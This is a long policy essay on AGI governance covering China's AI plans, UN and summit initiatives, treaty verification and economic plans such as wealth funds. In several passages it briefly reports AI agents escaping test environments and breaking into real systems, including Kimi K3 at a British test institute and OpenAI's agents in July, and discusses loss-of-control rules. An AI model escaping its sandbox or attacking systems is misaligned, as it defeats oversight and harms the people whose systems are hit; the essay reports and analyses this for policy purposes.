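The city of Beijing has also backed a project that is clearly about AGI. In 2020 it helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from the national science and education ministries. The institute's researchers are trying to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. Other local programmes are harder to classify. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 project teams, some of which could win large subsidies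 if they moved there. Contests for business applications suggest that "general AI" means general-purpose AI, while Shanghai's April 2025 programme covers embodied and brain-inspired AI, which suggests AGI.

China's largest national AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council set out in August 2025. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* describes it as a drive to speed up the use of AI in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. The policy aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2030 (CSET 2025). The policy does not refer directly to AGI, as the analyst Kyle Chan notes in his newsletter High Capacity.

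The five-year plan continues AI Plus in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. A draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, compared with a single sentence on paths to general AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The plan does include things an AGI project would need, such as better chips, more efficient training methods and a study of whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but Chinese companies would also need these to spread today's AI.

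In October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued guidelines on advanced technology that call for breakthroughs in AI theory but warn local governments against blind investment and make officials accountable for major losses it causes, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A mayor who put public money into an AGI laboratory with no product in sight could therefore be held accountable if the investment led to major losses.

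China's industry ministry reported in early December that the country's core AI industry now exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. The 2017 plan had set a target of 1 trillion yuan for 2030. China appears to have met that target years early, though officials may have widened their definition of the core industry since 2017. The plan's other aim for 2030, to lead the world in AI theory and technology, is much harder to measure.

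### Registration and the risk of losing control

China already has binding rules on AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the main ones with six other bodies, including the economic planner and the police ministry. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Regulators can suspend the service of a company that refuses to correct a violation.

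These rules would serve the same purpose if AGI were impossible. They apply because of a service's possible influence on the public, so a mediocre chatbot with millions of users needs more scrutiny than a highly capable model that few people use. They also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, according to Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A laboratory that built an AGI and used it only to design its next model would not have to register it. China's exemption is clearer than a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which European lawyers are still debating.

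Other official documents deal directly with AI that escapes control. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a declaration of principles. China's most influential AI standards body released version 2.0 in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. Neither version is binding, but Chinese regulators often draw on such standards work when writing rules.

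In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry went further with a policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the policy, users should keep the final say over what an agent does. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said would be the first in the world. These two measures are the closest China has come to policy on AGI risk, though they concern agents already on sale.

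Chinese officials have become more specific about AI risks since the summer's break-ins by American AI agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. A state-led safety benchmark, in development since July, seems to have more ordinary aims. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence.

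Chinese models have had such accidents too. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 also illustrates a weakness in the policy on agents. Like many leading Chinese models, it is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and modify it. A developer can stop an agent that runs on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's computer. Open release also helps defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

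Chinese leaders don't accept that these risks call for a slowdown. When American AI executives proposed one in September, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The newspaper also complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global, which is a fair objection whatever its motive. Chinese policymakers mostly treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, security assessments and state supervision can govern. Unlike Anthropic, they have not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

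### The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

American analysts have read the same plans in opposite ways. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology competition, judged that America had the better models but China was "more organized to pursue AGI". The memo cites two Beijing research institutes that openly aim for AGI, Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and China's infrastructure. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice the American figure, and had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry.

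Only the institutes are evidence about AGI in particular. The 2030 goal comes from the 2017 plan and covers AI as a whole, and power stations would serve any kind of data centre. The memo was also arguing for American "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, so the think tank had a reason to stress how organised China was. Eric Schmidt, who founded the think tank, and Selina Xu have since argued that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses of AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

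The Jamestown Foundation argues more carefully that Beijing can both spread AI and pursue AGI, because sales and public support from the first help fund the second. This would explain why plans for using AI in factories and hospitals also fund brain-inspired computing. But the argument often depends on translating *tongyong* ("general") as "AGI". When the industry ministry told its departments in June 2025 to plan for general and industry-specific large models, Jamestown concluded that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, but the ministry may only have wanted better software for factories.

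The work of state scientists is better evidence of China's plans. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring embodied AI as another route to AGI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must perceive and act in the physical world, briefed Xi and the Politburo in April 2025. Qian sees the influence of such scientists in the new five-year plan, which lists the technologies they favour.

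By contrast, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race misleading. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes from the five-year plan that Beijing is prioritizing the wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Xi did not mention AGI in his remarks to the Politburo session that Zheng briefed, and the official headline stressed applications. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said that China wants AI to solve practical problems of development.

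Company spending supports the same conclusion. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. Chinese companies compete more on efficiency, on winning users and on putting AI into physical products. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Wu calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

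Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will soon transform everything. She warns against relying on what officials and companies call their work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its AI had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American laboratory would probably describe both as steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. Analysts who infer a lack of ambition from the absence of AGI in speeches may therefore be seriously mistaken.

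Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come more slowly, from robots that learn from the physical world, rather than mainly from AI that writes code, as Americans assume. If they are right, China's factories would be an advantage and its shortage of advanced chips would matter less. Qian suspects that the shortage helped make this theory attractive.

The case that Chinese companies, at least, are aiming for the frontier has grown stronger since June 2026. After the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were neglecting the frontier. The same outlet had questioned the race a year earlier. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in June that he wanted to build a lasting AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. He was speaking at a company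 event that local authorities co-hosted.

The government's position has moved less. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi again promoted open-source AI and said AI must remain under human control, according to The Straits Times. In December the industry ministry promised to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Many Chinese scientists consider world models a step towards AGI, but robot makers need them whether or not they lead to AGI. There appears to be no public evidence of a national AGI project with its own budget and a reserved share of the country's scarce chips.

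A change in export policy would be a clearer sign. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on exports of its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said nobody had pressed them to stop open releases. Those releases win Chinese companies users around the world. If Beijing gave up that advantage to keep its best models at home, it would be treating them as strategic assets, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that aims only to spread AI as widely as possible.

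## The United Nations and the AI summits

China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. The United Nations avoids that problem because China and the United States are both members. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, runs an international campaign aimed at the UN that is specifically about AGI.

### The campaign for AGI rules

The think tank's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, explained the hurry in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the UN written after ChatGPT appeared. He estimated that countries might need ten or twenty years, or more, to ratify a treaty on AGI and build a system to enforce it. Some experts thought AGI could arrive within the same period. If both estimates were right, governments had to start on a treaty before they knew exactly what they would be governing.

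Glenn's proposals went further than anything governments have discussed since. An AGI that kept rewriting its own code would soon make a yearly inspection out of date, so Glenn wanted software to audit it continuously. In one of the paper's scenarios, a treaty lets Interpol, the international police organisation, freeze an AGI that has no licence or has failed its audit. Interpol cannot arrest anyone today, and it cannot shut down a data centre against the host country's wishes, so governments would first have to give it powers they have always kept for themselves.

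In 2025 the campaign found a sponsor close to the UN, the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The council is made up of former Assembly presidents and has prestige but no vote. David Wood compares it to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). The council convened nine experts under Glenn, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue from China. Their report (UNCPGA, 2025) uses the usual research definition of AGI. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel warned that AGI could emerge within the decade.

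The expert panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four proposals. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments early. A certification system would check that an AGI was secure, under control and not deceiving its makers. A framework convention, a type of treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, would cover both the risks and the sharing of benefits. The fourth proposal was only to study whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible, because the panel thought AGI would be far harder to manage than the nuclear materials that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects.

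### What became of the proposals

The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, and the Millennium Project followed up with briefings, a dinner with the president and translations. A year later, Glenn's slides for the Council of Presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), still listed a special session as something for member states to request. There appears to be no public sign that any has done so.

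The observatory does not exist. The UN's new scientific panel on AI will do some of the same work by assessing the technology regularly, but nobody has asked it to watch for AGI. No international body certifies advanced models either. Signers of the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration, plan to publish test results in a common format, which would help people compare models but would not certify that any of them is safe.

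The convention has made a little progress outside the UN. José Villalobos, a member of the expert panel, leads work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. No government has publicly proposed such a text for negotiation.

The agency has attracted the most political interest. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They and their co-signers asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. They also asked companies for mandatory testing before release. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*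 (2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The call does not use the term AGI, but it would be AGI policy if governments set its capability thresholds high enough. Nobody has chosen a threshold yet, and signing does not commit a signatory to any further action.

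The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, also has a council on AGI, but no government has to act on its conclusions.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 a UN advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. Member states took up both ideas in their Global Digital Compact that September, and the General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

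The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel summarises what researchers know and do not know about AI and writes shorter briefs on particular subjects. It cannot demand access to a model or tell a government what to do.

AGI is only a small part of the panel's work. Glenn's slides from May 2026 quote Bengio as regretting that the panel has no working group on AGI, though one group studies misalignment and related safety problems. Bengio said most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Some members, both ordinary academics and people with ties to industry, resisted what they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected the panel's report to mention that AI systems deceive people but not that this could lead to a loss of control.

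The preliminary report, released on 1 July, went somewhat further. According to dpa-AFX, it listed "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control as a risk, along with misinformation, discrimination and cyberattacks. Either Bengio had been too pessimistic or the members changed their minds in the final weeks. The panel still divides its attention among many other subjects, which is defensible for a body meant to serve nearly every country. A government whose people have no reliable electricity may reasonably care more about access to AI than about AGI developed in California.

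The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in a debate on AI, and including them is probably the meeting's main achievement so far. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had urged governments to aim for a roadmap for moving from scattered initiatives to implementation. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to start talks on a common framework, so the roadmap seems to be some way off.

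### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres made that request on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference, he called on states only "to begin discussions" on a framework, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

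Under the framework, independent testers would examine advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents to one another. Guterres wanted national systems to use similar enough assessments and vocabulary that a test in one country would be meaningful in another, but he did not want identical rules everywhere. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The framework is therefore very different from the convention the AGI panel wanted, and it does not single out AGI.

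Starting with national capacity makes practical sense, because a warning about an escaped AI agent is of little use to a government with nobody to receive it. Gill cited figures of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Guterres has proposed a fund to help, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named in the summit's closing declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

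Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that a government buying AI should be able to insist on an off-switch as a condition of purchase. Such a condition would not need a treaty, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless others make the same demand.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before serious negotiations can begin. The deadline will fall to his successor, who had not been chosen when he set it. Guterres said he would advise that person to make the subject a priority.

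### From Bletchley to Delhi

A separate series of summits, outside the UN, began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the United States, China, India and others agreed to a declaration on working together on the risks of frontier models, though it set no limits and created no duties. No other summit in the series has come as close to a shared position among the leading AI powers on the dangers of the most capable systems.

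At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made promises about intolerable risk, which they have kept unevenly. Eleven governments also agreed that their new testing agencies would share information and research, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*.

Later summits covered a wider range of subjects. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed it, including China, while the United States and Britain refused. The next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, covered subjects from energy use to AI in science. Its declaration created a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tests and technical tools that Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* describes as voluntary and non-binding.

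This time the United States signed, along with more than 80 other countries. The day before the declaration came out, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Signing was consistent with that statement because the declaration imposes no rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took American support as a sign that the text was acceptable to the companies. Stuart Russell was more positive, and thought that having any commitments at all mattered because countries could build binding ones on them. The summits since Bletchley give little support to his hope, because the statements have moved away from the dangers of frontier models even as more countries have signed.

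The next summit in the series will be in Geneva in 2027.

### The Paris Call

The summer's break-ins by AI agents brought the discussion back to those dangers. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a smaller meeting, partly by video, with governments, researchers and company heads including Altman and Amodei. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the first signatories were ten companies and six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain). Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

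The promises are more specific than Delhi's. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to interrupt them. The evaluations are to cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the results that are safe to publish are to go into a public repository. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The promise on liability is relevant to Mottley's question about the hacked bank.

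The Paris Call is part of AGI policy because it addresses loss of control, though it does not name AGI. It has the familiar weaknesses of no deadlines, no penalties and no international authority that can order a model to stop. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* adds that stopping a system spread over many servers is technically difficult, and that companies and researchers still disagree about how much access evaluators need. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the text but told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up.

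The United States and China did not join, nor did Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting. The American and Chinese governments have the most influence over frontier developers, so their absence matters more than how many others joined.

In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron suggested a way round this, arguing that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. The EU's AI Act already works in a similar way. If enough large markets adopted the same condition, a company could be bound without its own government's agreement. But the condition would not apply to a laboratory that used an AGI only internally and sold nothing abroad, and the US government would probably treat it as a trade barrier.

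### The safety report and the network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report is one of two products of the early summits that continue with little publicity. Governments commissioned it after Bletchley to review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026.

The report gives ministers from different countries a common account of the evidence, so they do not have to begin negotiations by arguing over whether models can help with hacking. The AGI panel of 2025 relied on the first edition in this way. But the report includes no model tests of its own and does not recommend particular policies, and a yearly review goes out of date quickly.

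The testing agencies that joined forces at Seoul now call themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They can compare methods, run the same test on the same model, and find out why their results differ. This work is essential to any agreement, since countries cannot agree on a limit to dangerous capabilities if each measures them differently. The signers of the Paris Call want to build their evaluations on the network's work.

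The network has no power to obtain a model. Each member depends on its own national law or on the developer's goodwill, and in September the White House was able to interrupt even the British institute's access. Member governments also want different things. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

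### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that stayed out of the Paris Call, have begun a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Trump and Xi Jinping set it up at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless as long as the two sides only talk, but before agreeing to limit "super intelligence", they would have to settle whether the term covered every chatbot or only systems far beyond human ability.

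Trump made clear that the dialogue would not slow American companies, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent described more ambitious aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

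Public statements did not settle how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether the channel works depends on these details. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and began attacking American hospitals, a quick call could persuade Washington that the attack was an accident, but only if officials in Beijing knew about it, had permission to admit it, and had someone to call.

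Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks and keep it under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He regarded this as separate from the competition over AI, and it probably is, which is why they could agree on it. A rule about who launches an attack would not reduce the lead of the country with the better model, but a limit on training would.

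They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why a binding agreement is hard

A binding limit on AGI would face three obstacles that the voluntary declarations avoid.

Governments disagree over what an agreement should limit. Norway and Finland want thresholds based on capability, American state laws base theirs on computation, and the American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed only about military decisions. Each choice leaves gaps, as national laws show. Many developing countries are more worried about being left behind than about frontier models, and would want something in return for signing. For this reason, the Bridgetown summit held one of its round tables on access and linguistic diversity.

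A country could also gain an advantage by leaving an agreement or cheating on it. If every country stops at an agreed level, all of them are safer, but one that secretly continues may gain a lead in science, weapons and business, and each government knows that the others face the same temptation. The side that is ahead has a further reason to refuse a limit, because accepting one would mean giving up its lead, and the side that is behind suspects that the limit is meant to keep it there. Trump's remarks and the China Daily editorial express these two concerns almost exactly.

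Fast progress makes cheating more attractive. At the pace METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI models can handle would grow roughly tenfold in a year. If inspections were annual, a country that broke the agreement just after one inspection could make that gain before the next. Inspectors would have to detect violations within weeks, early enough for other countries to respond before the cheater had gained much.

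The other arguments therefore depend on solving the problem of verification. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. An installation of that size is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators.

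The advantage does not last. At the rate of improvement Negele and colleagues estimated, the same model would need an eighth of the computation after two years. That is about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, which could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. An inspector also cannot tell from outside whether chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### Developing verification now

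One reply is that governments could develop the technical means of checking an agreement before they agree on its terms. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described a method in which software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, including the data and settings. An inspector could later choose a snapshot, repeat a small part of the training from the record, and check that the result matched, without having to watch every computer. A developer that had hidden a large training run would have snapshots it could not explain. Countries would also have to track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could assemble an unregistered cluster.

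The method has a realistic starting point because few companies make the most advanced chips. But chips already sold would need new software, and a government that controls a data centre might tamper with it. Inspectors would also have to work without taking trade secrets. The method would measure how much training took place, but people would still have to test what the finished model can do. Inspectors could not reach a model that is already free to download.

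These gaps are a reason to begin early, as scientists did with nuclear testing. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests, five years before their governments signed the first test ban. That treaty covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, in part because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban on them.

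Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks this approach is a distraction. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that governments should instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives if necessary. He is right that those laws could work sooner, but they would do little to reassure one government about what another's laboratories were doing, as a treaty would need to.

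Research on verification also costs far less than a pause and gives rivals no advantage. A few countries that already trust one another could test inspections at a volunteer data centre, perhaps through the network of institutes, and publish what went wrong. The Norwegian and Finnish call proposes an institution whose tasks would include helping with verification, but such a trial could start without it. Good verification tools would remove the most respectable reason for Trump or Xi to refuse an agreement, which is that the other side could cheat undetected, though they would not make either leader want one.

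## Plans for job losses and for AI emergencies

Even with a verifiable treaty, countries would need domestic plans for AGI, because large numbers of people might lose their jobs and a system might escape its developer's control. The most detailed plans for both problems come from outside government, and many of the economic plans come from the companies building the technology.

### OpenAI's ideas for the economy

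On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of ideas to help governments prepare for superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. The announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and they are not binding. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety.

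The tax proposals respond to governments' reliance on taxing people's pay, which provides much of their revenue. In the United States, payroll taxes fund most of Social Security. If AI did more of the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy while profits grew, so public programmes would lose income just as more people needed them. OpenAI suggests higher taxes on the richest people's capital gains, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps new taxes on automated labour. Companies that kept and trained their workers would get incentives linked to wages, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

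Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objects that such taxes would slow innovation, and cites research that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. This loss would be serious if AI progress is slow, because the country would give up investment to solve a problem it didn't have. It matters less if AGI arrives and its owners earn far more than they needed to justify building it, since a tax on that excess would discourage little investment. A tax on automated labour would also need a rule for telling software that replaces a worker from software that helps one, which is difficult because the same program often does both.

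OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay. The trials would "hold output and service levels constant" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI calls for 4 day workweek, capital taxes as AI reshapes jobs*), and the shorter week would become permanent if they succeeded. A worker who goes from 40 hours to 32 must produce 25% more per hour to get the same amount done. AI might make that possible for a programmer. It is harder to see how it would for a night nurse, whose job is partly to be present, so a hospital would have to hire more staff.

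The proposal closest to a usable AGI policy would tie benefits to economic data. Governments would track how AI affects wages and unemployment, and would expand unemployment pay and training once the figures passed thresholds fixed in advance, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*. A legislature could enact this now, and it would cost little unless the job losses came. American law already does something similar, extending unemployment benefits when a state's rate of insured unemployment reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its level in the previous two years. But that rate counts only people who have lost a job and claimed benefits. It would barely move if AI first led companies to stop hiring graduates, so a trigger designed for AI would need other measures as well.

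Opinions of the paper differ mostly over OpenAI's motives. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* describes it as marketing presented as policy, and notes that the section on helping workers start AI businesses gives state and federal government no role. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also raises the suspicion of self-interest but finds the paper more comprehensive than anything public institutions have produced. Both assessments can be right. OpenAI admits that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI", an unusual thing for a company to publish about itself. Even Nicastro praises one idea, benefits that follow workers from job to job, which would be useful even without AI.

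### What a wealth fund would have to be worth

OpenAI's paper proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies and in the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The paper leaves the hard part, working out who would pay for the fund, to policymakers and AI companies.

Norway's oil fund, which dates from 1990, manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation, so that it lasts indefinitely. At that rate, paying someone $1,000 a year takes about $33,300 of capital. The United States has around 340 million people, so a fund that paid everyone this dividend would need $11.3 trillion, about five times as much as Norway's holds. A dividend of $1,000 a month would need $136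 trillion, far more than all the companies on American stock exchanges are worth.

The sums on offer are much smaller. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares. Zuckerman thinks OpenAI could be worth $1 trillion or more when it goes public. At $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or $147 per American, and would pay each person about $4.40 a year.

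Senator Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June, a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, a half share of both would pay each American about $88 a year. For that share to pay $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth $22.7 trillion combined.

AGI might make such valuations possible, and faster growth would also raise returns. If the fund earned 10% after inflation, it could pay $1,000 a year from only $3.4 trillion. The fund would work like insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI takes over much of the economy. But it would fail if competition or free open-weight models passed most of the gains to customers instead of shareholders.

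The other problem is how the government would get the shares. Norway had oil money to invest, but the US government runs a deficit, so economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to buy them. Donated shares would avoid the borrowing, but Zuckerman suspects that the AI companies offering them really want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses.

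### The DeepMind assessments

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies for managing the disruption. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, and the DeepMind Institute published their essay in July. They judge each policy on four criteria: whether it gives people agency and strengthens democracy, whether it protects their welfare and makes society more resilient, whether governments could carry it out, and whether it would make sense in different economic scenarios.

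The wealth fund shows how these criteria can conflict. It could do well on welfare in a world with AGI and poorly in one without it, and it would be hard to carry out for the reasons above. Its effect on agency depends largely on who owns the assets. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI. A basic income gives people cash, and basic services give them things such as health care. Under basic capital, each person owns assets outright, whereas in a sovereign wealth fund the state owns them. Ownership would matter a great deal after AGI because people whose work nobody needs cannot strike. If their income also depended on a yearly vote, they would have little power to object if the government cut it.

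A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures across scenarios that run from a mild shock to an economy with no human labour. It favours a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax office. For example, if the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets a further $7,000, and payments stop when earnings reach $24,000.

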